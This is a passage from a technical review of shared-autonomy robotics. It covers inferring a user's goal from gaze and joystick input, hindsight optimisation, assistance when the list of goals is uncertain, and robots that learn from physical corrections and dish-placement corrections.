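| Joystick commands | The joystick | 95% |
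| Position of the arm | The robot | almost 100% |
| Posture and face | Stereo camera on a tripod | 84% |
| Muscle activity in the forearm | Armband with eight sensors | 21% |

About four fifths of the runs in HARMONIC have no muscle data because the recording software often failed to start. The dataset is therefore a good source on gaze and joystick movements, but a poor one for judging whether muscle activity would add anything to those signals.

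### Five patterns of hand and eye

Newman next asked whether gaze and joystick movements form recognisable patterns when taken together. Eye movements alone have well-known building blocks. In a fixation the eyes rest on one point, in a saccade they jump to another, and in a smooth pursuit they follow something that moves. None of these describes what the hand is doing, so Newman looked through the HARMONIC recordings and defined five joint patterns:

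| Pattern | Joystick | Eyes | Share of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | At rest | Move around the scene | 23% |
| Pursuit | Moves the robot | Follow the robot | 18% |
| Correction | Moves the robot | Glance back and forth between a home point and another part of the scene | 24% |
| Mode switch | Button press | Anything | 22% |
| Toggle | Short, quick taps | Follow the robot's hand closely | 13% |

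A correction could be especially useful to a robot because the person's glances away from the home point may land on their target. This gaze pattern is unrelated to the corrections Ruth makes when she moves a mug to another rack.

Newman used only the trials without assistance. The mode switches could be labelled by a program, which took the five video frames before and after each button press. The other patterns needed hand labels, which exist for ten participants. Two of the ten had too much missing gaze data, which left eight. Newman then trained recurrent neural networks, which read a signal step by step, to name the pattern in each sequence. Some received only gaze or only joystick data, and others received both. Newman also tested the networks on a synthetic version of the task, in which a simulated robot, gaze point and goal moved around a blank image. The best accuracies were as follows:

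| Input | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and joystick | 70.0% | 96.6% |
| Joystick alone | 69.3% | 90.1% |
| Gaze alone | 56.4% | 92.0% |
| Always guessing the commonest pattern | 24.2% | 33.8% |

All of these models clearly beat guessing, so the patterns are not just a product of the labelling. Adding gaze to the joystick also helped in the clean synthetic data, but made almost no difference in the real data. The published accuracies all fit a test set of 303 sequences. If the test set was that size, the combined model got 212 right and the joystick model 210, which is too small a difference to show that gaze adds anything.

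The pattern definitions also favour the joystick. A mode switch is a button press, and the joystick data included the current mode. Exploration begins when the joystick comes to rest and ends when it moves again, and toggling consists of quick taps. Only the distinction between pursuit and correction depends mainly on the eyes. Gaze may therefore still be informative about what people want, despite this result.

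### Whether the robot has to learn each person anew

Newman also tested how well the combined model works for someone new, by holding out each labelled participant in turn and training on the rest. Accuracy averaged 59.5%, about ten points below the pooled result, and ranged from 46% to 70% across participants. In the same test on fixations, saccades and smooth pursuits, accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 69.2%. Newman infers that people differ in how they coordinate hand and eye, that robots need to adapt to each individual, and that a general representation of behaviour is unlikely to be enough for value-aligned assistance.

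People probably do differ in this way, but the evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak. With only eight participants, the average could easily be off by five points or more. The pooled figure is also the best of more than twenty configurations. Models that received both signals in the same raw form scored from 62.4% to 70.0%, depending on their size and where they merged the two signals. Comparing the best of these with an average over held-out people exaggerates the gap.

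Inconsistent labelling is another possible cause. An algorithm labelled the basic eye movements by the same rule for everyone, but someone labelling the joint patterns by hand may distinguish pursuit from correction differently from one participant to the next. A model would then do worse on a new participant even if everyone behaved alike.

Even if the whole drop is real, more training data might fix it without personalisation. Seven people provide few examples of steering styles, and a model trained on seven hundred might handle a new person well. Testing this would require comparing a model trained on many strangers with one adapted to the user. Five unassisted trials in a single session also cannot show whether a person's patterns change over time, so they offer little support for the claim that personalisation must be continual.

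The largest gap in the argument is that the model identifies patterns, not goals. A robot that mistakes Leo's toggling for pursuit may still take the fork to the correct marshmallow. Testing whether differences between people matter for assistance requires predicting the goal.

### Predicting the goal itself

Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni (2021), in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, used the HARMONIC dataset to infer people's goals from their gaze. Participants had told the experimenters beforehand which marshmallow they wanted, so the researchers could check the inferred goal against the stated one. They kept only successful trials without assistance, which left 64 of 120, and labelled by hand what the person was looking at in each fixation. Each trial had about 60 fixations, but only 16% of all fixations were on a marshmallow. People looked at the robot more often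 than at the marshmallows, and in six trials they never looked at a marshmallow.

The team tried two ways of turning looks into a belief. The simpler one counts how often the person looked at each goal, written $n_g$, and ignores everything else:

$$P(g \mid \text{looks}) = \frac{e^{n_g}}{\sum_{g'} e^{n_{g'}}}$$

If Leo looks twice at morsel A, once at B and never at C, this gives A 67%, B 24% and C 9%.

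The other method also uses the order of the looks, how long they last, and the looks at the robot. It uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical mix of things to look at. The team trained one model for each of the three marshmallows, then checked which model made the observed sequence most probable. This is Bayes' rule with equal priors, but the likelihood comes from recorded behaviour, so there is no rationality parameter to set. In one trial, the person glanced at both wrong marshmallows on the way to the right one. Counting looks failed there, but people heading for that marshmallow sometimes did the same in the training data, so the hidden Markov model predicted the goal correctly.

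| Method | Accuracy over 64 trials |
|---|---|
| Joystick | 53.1% |
| Counting looks | 57.8% |
| Sequence of looks | 67.1% |
| Sequence of looks, participants not in the training data | 59.4% |

Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The sequence model predicted about nine more trials correctly than the joystick did, and about six more than counting. For new participants, it predicted about five fewer correctly. This drop is in line with Newman's claim about individual differences, but the sample is small enough that it could be luck, and Aronson and colleagues describe the two results as comparable.

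Gaze also seemed to reveal the goal sooner. In half of the trials usable for this comparison, the sequence model settled on the right marshmallow within the first 9% of the trial, compared with 32% for counting and 45% for the joystick, though the joystick figure is based on only nine trials. The joystick's delay makes sense because participants spent roughly the first half of each trial turning the robot's hand into position, which requires the same joystick movements whatever the goal.

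Belardinelli's review *Gaze-based intention estimation* calls eye movements a "very early and reliable behavioural cue". In HARMONIC they were early but not reliable. When people never looked at any marshmallow, the counting method correctly kept the probability of each at one third, since it had no evidence. The sequence model made a prediction anyway and gave the true goal a probability near zero. Such confident mistakes are worse than no prediction if a robot acts on them. However, the joystick was not especially likely to fail in the trials where gaze failed, so Aronson and colleagues suggested combining the two.

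### Gaze and joystick on a live robot

Aronson and Admoni tested combining gaze with joystick input in 2022 and worked out when it should help. Suppose a robot has to move right to reach either of two goals, one at the upper right and one at the lower right. Far from the goals, the best movement is almost the same for both, so the robot doesn't need to know which one the person wants. Close to the goals, the person has to push up or down, which reveals the choice. In between, the best path is already diagonal, but a person who can push along only one axis at a time will sensibly keep pushing right. An early look at the goal helps only at this middle distance, where the robot needs to know the goal but can't infer it from the joystick.

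They also proved that the joystick is enough when people are noisily rational and free to choose any movement. Let $R_{\min}$ be the loss from the second-best movement, $R_{\max}$ the loss from the worst, and $|A|$ the number of possible movements. Once $R_{\min}$ is large enough for the robot to do the right thing whenever it observes the ideal push, the expected loss from its assistance obeys

$$E[\text{loss}] \le \frac{R_{\max}}{1+\dfrac{e^{R_{\min}}}{|A|-1}}$$

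If Leo's plate holds only morsels A and C, his three pushes and their costs give $R_{\min} = 1$ and $R_{\max} = 2$, so the limit is 0.85. If the cost of every mistake is multiplied by five, the limit falls to 0.13, because Leo is then much less likely to push the wrong way. People's pushes therefore become clear when a mistake would have serious consequences. This result does not hold under modal control, because the joystick may not be able to express the best movement. Aronson and Admoni stress that the interface is then at fault, not the user.

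For the experiment, 12 people at home used a joystick, a screen-mounted eye tracker and a video feed to steer a robot in the laboratory towards one of two mugs. The robot started midway between the mugs, whose handles pointed in different directions. People usually began by moving forward and tilting the hand, which is the same for both mugs. A robot that already knew the goal could meanwhile move sideways and turn the hand to fit the right handle. It predicted the goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both by multiplying the two probabilities:

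$$P(g \mid \text{gaze, joystick}) \propto P(g \mid \text{gaze})\,P(g \mid \text{joystick})$$

If the probability that the person wants the left mug is 90% based on gaze and 30% based on the joystick, multiplying the probabilities for each mug gives 0.27 for the left and 0.07 for the right, so the robot favours the left mug with a probability of 79%.

In 21 of the 47 trials with the combined method, gaze provided a prediction within the first 20 seconds. These trials were shorter than those with the joystick method, and people used the joystick less. As the theory predicts, the robot's help also began earlier in the sideways direction, where the goal mattered, but at the usual time in the forward direction, where it did not. However, early looks were not randomly assigned. People may have looked early when they were more alert or more decided, which could itself have made those trials faster.

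Over all trials, the combined method was no better than the joystick alone. Gaze came too late in nine trials and gave no prediction in 17. With gaze alone, trials took significantly longer than with either other method. The worst failures were wrong predictions. If someone glanced at the wrong mug, the robot moved towards it. The person then watched the robot's hand and the wrong mug to avoid a collision, and the robot treated these looks as further evidence for the wrong mug. One participant compared it to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel". People could not correct the robot by pushing the joystick the other way, because in the gaze-only condition it didn't use the joystick to infer the goal.

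This explains why gaze could be a better guide to the goal than the joystick in recordings but a worse one on a live robot. In the recordings without assistance, the robot never acted on its guess, so a wrong guess could not change where people looked next. The multiplication rule has a related weakness, since it assumes that gaze and joystick movements are independent once the goal is known, but a robot heading for the wrong mug influences both. Aronson and Admoni sensibly suggest using gaze for a first guess and ignoring it once the joystick distinguishes the goals.

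Participants' gaze in this study seems to have been natural, because eight of the 12 noticed no response to it in any condition and only one correctly identified which conditions used it.

### Arms that people command with their eyes

Most systems built for people who cannot use a joystick rely on explicit gaze, where the person deliberately looks at something to give a command. The robot then doesn't have to guess why a person is looking at a cup, but only if it can tell a command from an ordinary look. Designers call the failure to distinguish them the Midas touch problem. Fischer-Janzen and colleagues attribute it to reflexive eye movements, distraction, overlapping objects and inaccurate trackers, among other causes. People also do not always pay attention to what they are looking at. In an interview study they cite, a participant said they were looking at the interviewer while focusing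 on a bottle in the background. Fatigue, drooping eyelids and squints also make tracking less accurate, which matters for a technology meant for people with severe disabilities.

In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven (2026) attach a small pictogram to each object, such as a "drink" symbol on a cup. The user selects both the object and the task by looking at the symbol for a set time. Because the symbol is smaller than the cup, people are less likely to select it by accident.

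The system also avoids a common source of error in measuring gaze. Many gaze-controlled arms calculate an object's position relative to the user's head, so the estimate is wrong if the glasses slip or the system measures a head movement incorrectly. Here the camera on the glasses only has to identify the object. The software then matches visual details in its image with those from a second camera on the robot, which measures where the object is. The system selected the right object and task in up to 97.9% of measurements. This figure is not comparable with the 67.1% for natural gaze, because here people were trying to be understood and the symbols specified the task. It also doesn't include whether the robot then delivered the drink.

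Gaze leaves out detail even when the robot interprets it correctly. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) compared gaze with a joystick in a virtual-reality simulation of work on the Moon. Participants looked at a target and confirmed it, and the robot then did the grasping and placing. This was much faster than steering by joystick, and people reported a lower workload. But when an object had to go in an exact spot, people placed it more accurately with the joystick because they could keep adjusting its position. The study therefore proposes that people choose the target by gaze, let the robot do most of the movement, and finish by hand where precision matters.

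## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

Many systems for shared autonomy, in which the person's commands and the robot's decisions jointly determine the motion, predict the person's goal and start to help only when their confidence in one goal passes a threshold. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this predict-then-act in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. Waiting may make mistakes less likely, such as following a glance to the wrong mug, which can be worse than no help. But the person may have done most of the work by the time the robot assists. When people used a predict-then-act system to steer a fork towards one of three bites of food, the system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold and assisted for only 31% of the time.

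A robot can instead act on its whole belief. If Leo's robot gives morsel A 69%, B 22% and C 9%, it can look for a movement that helps him whichever one he wants, rather than assuming he wants A or doing nothing.

### Moving towards all the morsels

Suppose the three morsels lie in a row, 10 cm apart, and the fork starts 40 cm in front of B. The robot can move the fork 10 cm before Leo's next push. The table shows the fork's distance from each morsel after that move, and the average of those distances weighted by each morsel's probability.

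| Movement | To A | To B | To C | Average, equal belief | Average, belief 69/22/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 cm | 40.0 cm | 41.2 cm | 40.8 cm | 41.0 cm |
| Forward | 31.6 cm | 30.0 cm | 31.6 cm | 31.1 cm | 31.3 cm |
| Left | 40.0 cm | 41.2 cm | 44.7 cm | 42.0 cm | 40.7 cm |

Moving forward is clearly the best of these three options under either belief. If Leo does want A, heading straight for it would leave 31.2 cm to go instead of 31.6 cm, so the robot's uncertainty puts him only 4 millimetres behind. The robot can also tilt the fork, which has to point down before it can spear anything. This rotation is the same for all three morsels, and doing it by hand is tedious because Leo has to switch the joystick to another mode.

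Once the fork is near the plate, the movements needed to reach different morsels have less in common. When the fork is halfway between two morsels that Leo is equally likely to want, any movement towards one takes it away from the other, so the robot has to leave the choice to him.

### Hindsight optimisation

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) turned this idea into a general method. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, the same type of problem that the assistance game reduces to. The robot can observe the position $x$ of its arm, but the person's goal $g$ is a hidden part of the state. Each joystick command $u$ is an observation that provides information about $g$. The method assumes that the person keeps the same goal throughout and steers as if the robot were not helping.

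In the experiments, the robot went through these steps 50 times a second:

1. It reads the command $u$ and updates its belief $b(g)$ by Bayes' rule, with a maximum entropy model of how people steer.
2. For each goal it calculates the cost-to-go $Q_g(x,u,a)$. This is the total cost of reaching $g$ if the robot makes the movement $a$ now and does whatever is best for $g$ afterwards.
3. It multiplies each cost-to-go by the probability of that goal and adds up the results:

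$$Q(b,u,a) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

4. It moves in the direction that reduces this sum fastest.

The distances in the table are a simple cost-to-go, and the last two columns are the sum in step 3. The experiments used a slightly more elaborate cost, which was constant at every step far from a target and shrank close to one. The robot's help therefore faded as the fork neared the target, so the person could make the last adjustments. If a goal had several acceptable end positions, such as different grips on a cup, the robot used the one with the lowest cost.

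The belief update counts only the person's commands. If the robot also counted the motion of the arm, its own movement towards A would be evidence for A, and it would become more confident in its first guess without learning anything new from the person. This precaution is not enough for gaze, because people look at what the robot is doing, so its movement still affects the evidence.

Step 2 contains a shortcut. An exact solution would look for the one strategy that has the lowest expected cost while the goal is unknown, taking into account what the robot might learn on the way. That is generally intractable with continuous positions and movements. The shortcut, known as QMDP or hindsight optimisation, instead finds the best strategy for each goal separately and then averages the costs. If $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ is the cost of following strategy $\pi$ from position $x$ when the goal is $g$, then

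$$\mathbb{E}_g\Big[\min_{\pi} V_g^{\pi}(x)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_g\Big[V_g^{\pi}(x)\Big]$$

The left side is the shortcut and the right side is the exact value. The shortcut gives a lower cost because it assumes the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next movement.

Because the shortcut assumes that the goal is about to become known, the robot also never acts merely to gather information. It could, for instance, move the fork to a spot from which A and C lie in opposite directions, so that Leo's next push would show which of the two he wants. An exact solution might include this detour, but under the shortcut's assumption it would only add time.

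Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the person is steering all the time. If two goals require different movements, the person's input will differ too, and if they require the same movement, the robot doesn't need to distinguish them. They also cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers to its questions. The argument is weaker at the middle distance that Aronson and Admoni described, where the robot needs to know the goal but can't infer it from the use of a joystick with modes, so asking could help.

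### What users gained and gave up

The table shows how acting on the whole belief performed relative to predict-then-act in three studies by Javdani and colleagues.

| | Grasping an object | Spearing a bite of food | Wrapping gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| Completion time | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| Joystick input | Less | Less | No joystick |
| Feeling of control | Lower | Lower | Not asked |
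| Preference | Not significant, leaning towards predict-then-act | Whole belief | No difference |

In the grasping study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were faster with the whole-belief method, and they noticed this. Even so, their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (whole belief), though with so few people this was not significantly different from a neutral 4. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred the whole-belief method let the robot do most of the work and pushed only to correct it. Those who preferred predict-then-act often pushed against the robot's help.

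In the eating study, 23 able-bodied people used a commercially available assistive arm in a set-up much like HARMONIC's. The team excluded one person who had not understood the task. Everyone made five attempts with each of four methods: steering alone, predict-then-act, the whole-belief method, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. With the whole-belief method, people took 18.5 seconds on average to position the fork, which was less time than predict-then-act took to begin helping. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes with the whole-belief method. People also speared the bite they wanted significantly more often with it than with predict-then-act or steering alone. Predict-then-act reduced joystick movement compared with steering alone, but did not significantly improve speed, success or the number of mode switches.

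This time people ranked the whole-belief method significantly above predict-then-act, which was the only significant difference between any two methods in the ranking. Full autonomy was the fastest of the four, but on average people ranked it below steering alone, and many complained that it didn't let them choose their marshmallow.

Javdani and colleagues suggest that people's preferences differed because the hard part comes at a different point in each task. Grasping needed little rotation, and the predict-then-act robot could do it at the end, once it had identified the object. A fork has to be turned first, and by the time the robot had a confident enough prediction to help, people had already cycled through the control modes and turned it themselves. This explanation seems plausible, but the studies also used different robots, joysticks and participants, so they cannot isolate the cause.

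The 29.4 seconds also depend on a design choice. The predict-then-act robot based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target, and its confidence was zero beyond a set limit. A higher limit would have made it help sooner, but it would also have given more help towards the wrong bite. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that waiting has drawbacks, but they could differ with another limit.

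In the gift-wrapping study, a person tied ribbons on four boxes while a robot stamped the lids. The robot had to avoid whichever box the person was working on. The predict-then-act robot committed to a box once its prediction reached 50%, then stopped watching. In eight of its 26 trials, its hand came within 8 cm of the person's, which the team counted as a collision. This never happened with the whole-belief method, which kept updating. That method took longer, 65.9 seconds against 60.6, because the robot moved more slowly. People's ratings depended on whether there had been a collision, not on the method itself.

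### How two good commands make a bad one

The predict-then-act robot in the first two studies blended its own command with the person's, using the weighted average from HARMONIC, in which γ is the robot's share. Blending is simple and fast, but the robot never checks whether the average is a sensible movement.

Suppose a glass of water stands between the fork and Leo's morsel. Leo steers forward and to the left to get round it, while the robot has planned a path forward and to the right. Either path would work, but at γ = 0.5 the left and right parts cancel, and the fork goes straight into the glass.

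The hindsight method can in principle avoid this, because the robot observes Leo's command first and then evaluates what its own movement would add. This only works if the cost function includes the glass. In the experiments, the cost depended only on the distance to the targets, so the calculation would not have steered the fork around an obstacle.

Blending and acting on the whole belief are also compatible. Jeon, Losey and Sadigh (2020), in *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, blend the person's command with a robot command that points towards every goal in proportion to its probability:

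$$a = \sum_g b(g)\,(g - x)$$

When each morsel is equally likely to be the goal, the robot moves the fork to the centre of the morsels. The system also changes what the joystick does. It mainly selects a goal at first, then controls how the robot cuts, stabs or scoops the food once one goal is clearly the most likely. Ten able-bodied students prepared two dishes faster with this combination than with either part alone or with neither.

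However, a robot that is confident about a person's goal can prevent them from switching to another. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who headed for one coffee cup and then changed their minds. If they did so after the robot had become confident, no push on the joystick would move it towards the other cup. The team fixed this by training the joystick mapping to keep movements towards every goal available. The hindsight method has a milder version of the problem because it assumes a fixed goal. Leo's old pushes towards A continue to count against C until he has made enough new ones to outweigh them.

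### Goals that are not on the list

All of these methods need a list of possible goals, and Bayes' rule gives no probability to a goal that isn't on it. In *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022), the robot's list contained a notepad and a roll of tape, but the user wanted to open a drawer next to the notepad. Every push towards the drawer made the notepad more probable. The robot pulled towards the notepad while the user pulled towards the drawer, and the arm got stuck.

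A short calculation shows where such an arm stops. Say the person wants $g^*$, the robot is heading for $g$, and each pushes in proportion to the distance from their own goal. The arm stops where the two commands cancel:

$$(1-\gamma)(g^* - x) + \gamma(g - x) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |g^* - x| = \gamma\,|g^* - g|$$

If the drawer handle is 20 cm from the notepad and γ is 0.6, the hand stops 12 cm short of the handle. Jonnavittula and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their own system when it is fully confident but wrong. To do better, the robot has to lower γ when it doesn't recognise what the person is doing.

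SARI does this without a list of goals. It relies on people repeating important tasks, and uses three neural networks. The first compresses the person's commands so far into a short code for the task. The second uses this code and the arm's position to predict what the person would do next, based on earlier occasions, and the robot uses the prediction as its help. The third estimates whether the current behaviour resembles anything in the robot's records, and sets γ accordingly. To train the third network, the team distorted recorded movements to produce examples of unfamiliar behaviour. The robot retrains all three networks between tasks, so behaviour it doesn't recognise at first can become familiar later. The hardest case is a new goal close to an old one, because the person's commands then look almost the same.

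Jonnavittula and colleagues tested SARI in two studies, each with ten non-disabled people, and in a pilot with one disabled user. The first study measured effort as the share of the task during which the person was steering. SARI reduced the effort of reaching for the notepad and the tape about as much as a Bayesian method that knew both goals. Participants then taught SARI two new tasks, reaching for a cup and opening the drawer, by doing them. After six repetitions the robot took over part of the work, and opening the drawer took significantly less effort than without help. SARI still helped with the original goals afterwards.

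The second study used longer tasks: dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring from a soup can and stirring with a spatula. The team compared SARI with CASA, which learns a cost function for each task and then infers which task the person is doing. When people tried a task that neither system knew, CASA's confidence stayed near the maximum its settings allowed, and it slowed them down. SARI's confidence was much lower, and it left them in control. Nine of the ten participants preferred SARI to both CASA and steering the robot without help. The team trained both systems on expert demonstrations to save time, so the study shows that SARI can hand back control but doesn't test whether it can learn from these users.

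In simulation, SARI stayed accurate as the number of goals grew to 20, but it performed worse as the number of skills grew to eight, because different skills pass through similar positions. People may also stop steering once they trust the robot, which would leave it with fewer commands to learn from.

A robot can instead build its list of goals from what it sees. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses a camera on the robot's hand to find possible targets in a scene it has not seen before. This worked about as well as giving the robot the person's intent in advance, and took less time and input than steering without help. But a list of objects doesn't include everything a person might do with them, such as drink from a cup, rinse it or move it out of the way. Vision-language models could in principle suggest such uses, and *Casper* (2025) uses them to infer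 a wide range of intents in assistive teleoperation. *I See What You Want* (2026) uses the visual history of the teleoperation to infer the operator's intent at several levels. With more possible goals, a robot is less often certain early on, which strengthens the case for acting on its belief about all of them.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by having users say what they want. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements, then controls the robot's reach. Such models tend to fail at contact, so the system prompts the user to step in when the robot is about to touch something, and the user's commands adjust the model's movements. This approach succeeded more often than the model alone and was less work for users than ordinary teleoperation.

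### Who should take the initiative

Speaking to the robot also determines when it starts helping, which the other methods leave open. The robot can act before a request, wait for one, or step in when the person seems to be struggling. Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues compared these options in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, where 18 people arranged objects on a tray with a robot. In one condition, the robot helped only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it stepped in when the next step took longer than expected. In a third, it helped whenever it could without getting in the way.

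Of the 18 people, 13 liked the proactive robot best, four preferred to ask for help, and one chose the robot that waited for signs of trouble. Twelve of the 18 said they would rather let the robot take the initiative. Asking for help was slower than proactive help in both types of task, and slower than the waiting robot in one. People still rated the interaction better when they could ask than when the robot waited for trouble. So they accepted slower help in order to decide when it came, but only when the alternative was a robot that did little on its own.

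Even this limited preference for control may have arisen because people disliked getting less help, rather than having less control. The waiting robot moved only one or two objects per task, close to the minimum, whereas in the other conditions the robot did about half of the work. The eating study is better evidence that control matters in itself. People tended to rank steering alone above full autonomy, although it was slower and more work, but that difference was not significant either.

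The tray study also made proactive help unusually safe, because the robot knew the finished arrangement from the start. Leo's robot doesn't know which morsel he wants. If a correct guess saves him $s$ seconds and a wrong one costs him $c$ seconds to undo, acting unasked saves time on average only if the probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{s+c}$$

Suppose that lowering the fork onto the right morsel saves 10 seconds and lowering it onto the wrong one wastes 30. The robot then has to be more than 75% sure of its choice to save time on average. After Leo pushes the joystick left once, the robot is 69% sure he wants morsel A, so it should wait. After a second push it is 89% sure and can lower the fork. It can tilt the fork down before Leo touches the joystick, because he will need that for any of the three morsels.

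## Learning from corrections made during the task

A robot that acts before it is certain will sometimes make a mistake, and the person may correct it. Suppose the robot places a tall glass mug on the top rack of the dishwasher and Ruth moves it to the bottom. The robot can now learn from both the placement she rejected and the one she preferred.

If she had left the mug where it was, the robot would have learned less. She may have thought the top rack was ideal or merely good enough, or she may not have been looking. Say that moving a dish costs her an effort $c$, measured on the same scale as her rewards. She moves the mug only if

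$$R(\text{her placement}) - R(\text{robot's placement}) > c$$

A correction is therefore evidence that Ruth likes her placement enough better to be worth the trouble of moving the mug. If she leaves the mug alone, that is evidence only that no other placement would be better by more than $c$, provided that she noticed the mug. The robot would also learn less from a bare "no", which in a machine with 25 places would leave 24 open, whereas a correction points to one. Even so, a correction only compares two options, so Ruth may prefer the bottom rack to the top for this mug but might like washing it by hand more than either.

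### Pushing the robot's arm

People can correct how a robot moves as well as where it puts things. Say Omar's robot is carrying coffee over his laptop and he pushes its arm aside. Under impedance control, the most common way to control a robot that people may touch, the arm yields to a push like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so Omar would have to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, so the robot should treat the push as evidence of what they want.

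Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of its features, as in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. When Omar pushes, it goes through these steps:

1. It bends its planned path $\xi_r$ smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, $\xi_h$, is its estimate of the path Omar wants.
2. It adds up the features along each path, which gives $\Phi(\xi_h)$ and $\Phi(\xi_r)$.
3. It moves its estimated weights $\hat\theta$ towards the features of the path Omar wants:

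$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

4. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows that one for the rest of the task.

Step 3 follows from a noisily rational model of the person. The robot assumes that people push it towards paths with a higher reward, and that their weights probably lie near its starting guess $\hat\theta^0$. After several approximations, the most probable weights are the ones that maximise

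$$\sum_{\tau} \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h^{\tau}) - \Phi(\xi_r^{\tau})\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\lVert \theta - \hat\theta^0 \rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ counts the pushes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update. The learning rate α thus expresses how far the robot expects the person's weights to be from its starting guess. Unlike Leo's robot, which kept a probability for each morsel, this one keeps only its single best estimate, because a full belief over all possible weights would take too long to compute while someone is pushing.

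The table works through one push with α = 0.5. The feature values are made up.

| Feature | Planned path | Path after the push | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.20 |
| Closeness to the table | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.05 |
| Uprightness of the cup | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.10 |

Omar's push has taught the robot to keep away from the laptop. Because the push also happened to raise and turn the robot's hand, the robot has wrongly learned that he likes his coffee carried slightly higher and at a tilt. Losey and colleagues reduce such unintended learning by having the robot update only the feature that changed most, which here is the distance from the laptop.

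Ten people tested the basic method with a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot started each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it by pushing. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less pushing time than one using impedance control, and its path was closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, against 1.7 for impedance control, but they did not find it more predictable.

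Losey and colleagues could not observe what each participant privately wanted, so they set the objective themselves and demonstrated the desired path beforehand. The study is good evidence that people can convey a known objective by pushing the robot. It doesn't test whether the robot would discover a preference that the person had not been shown. The learning robot's large advantage was also to be expected, because the robot it outperformed could not learn.

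A second study, with 12 people, compared updating every feature with updating only one. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, the one-feature rule learned weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule was better at keeping the tilt correct but learned the height less accurately. With the one-feature rule, participants found they had to undo fewer things the robot had learned wrongly, though they pushed about as long and as hard with either rule. Updating only one feature therefore seems worthwhile when pushes are clumsy and several things need fixing.

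Both rules also treat each push as separate evidence. If Omar pushes the arm away from the laptop and then nudges it back from the edge of the table, the robot can make sense of the second push only by considering the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore has the robot learn from connected corrections together.

### Moving a dish

Newman uses the same kind of update for objects. The robot keeps a table of weights $\hat g$ that link objects to locations. When it has to place an object, it adds up the weights that link the object to each location and chooses the location with the highest total. After a correction it changes the table:

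$$\hat g \leftarrow \hat g - \alpha\,\big(\psi(\text{object})\cdot\psi(\text{robot's placement}) - \psi(\text{object})\cdot\psi(\text{corrected placement})\big)$$

The function ψ describes an object or a location as a list of numbers, and each product selects the weights for a pairing of the two. The robot lowers the weights for the placement the person rejected and raises those for the one they preferred. If the person leaves the object alone, the two terms cancel and the weights stay the same, so the robot can't learn from approval with this rule.

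In the simplest version, each object has its own row in the table. Suppose all the weights start at zero, α is 0.5, and Ruth moves the tall glass mug from the top rack to the bottom. The mug's weight for the top rack falls to −0.5 and its weight for the bottom rack rises to 0.5. The robot will put this mug on the bottom rack next time, but the row for a glass bowl still contains only zeros.

In the other version, the rows stand for features that objects share, such as glass, plastic, tall and short. The mug is glass and tall, so both rows change by the same amounts. The next table gives the bottom rack's score minus the top rack's for four dishes. The robot chooses the bottom rack when the difference is positive.

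| Dish | After Ruth moves the mug down | If she then moves the glass bowl up | If she instead moves the plastic beaker up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall glass mug | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Short glass bowl | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tall plastic beaker | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short plastic cup | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After Ruth moves a tall glass mug to the bottom rack, the robot starts putting both glass items and tall items there, including the glass bowl. If she moved the mug only because it was too tall for the top rack, she will move the bowl back up, and the robot will drop what it learned about glass but keep what it learned about height. If she moved the mug because it was glass, she will leave the bowl where it is and correct the tall plastic beaker instead. Updating only the feature that changed most would not tell the two reasons apart, since material and height changed equally.

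Newman compared the two versions in a simulation, starting with eight simulated preferences that put similar objects in similar places, such as glass bowls near glass cups. Newman then mixed these with random preferences in different proportions and measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost by not choosing the best placement. When similar objects belonged together, the robot with shared features learned slightly faster. It was also better at placing objects it had not encountered before, which the robot with one row per object could not learn to do. As the preferences became more random, shared features did worse than separate rows.

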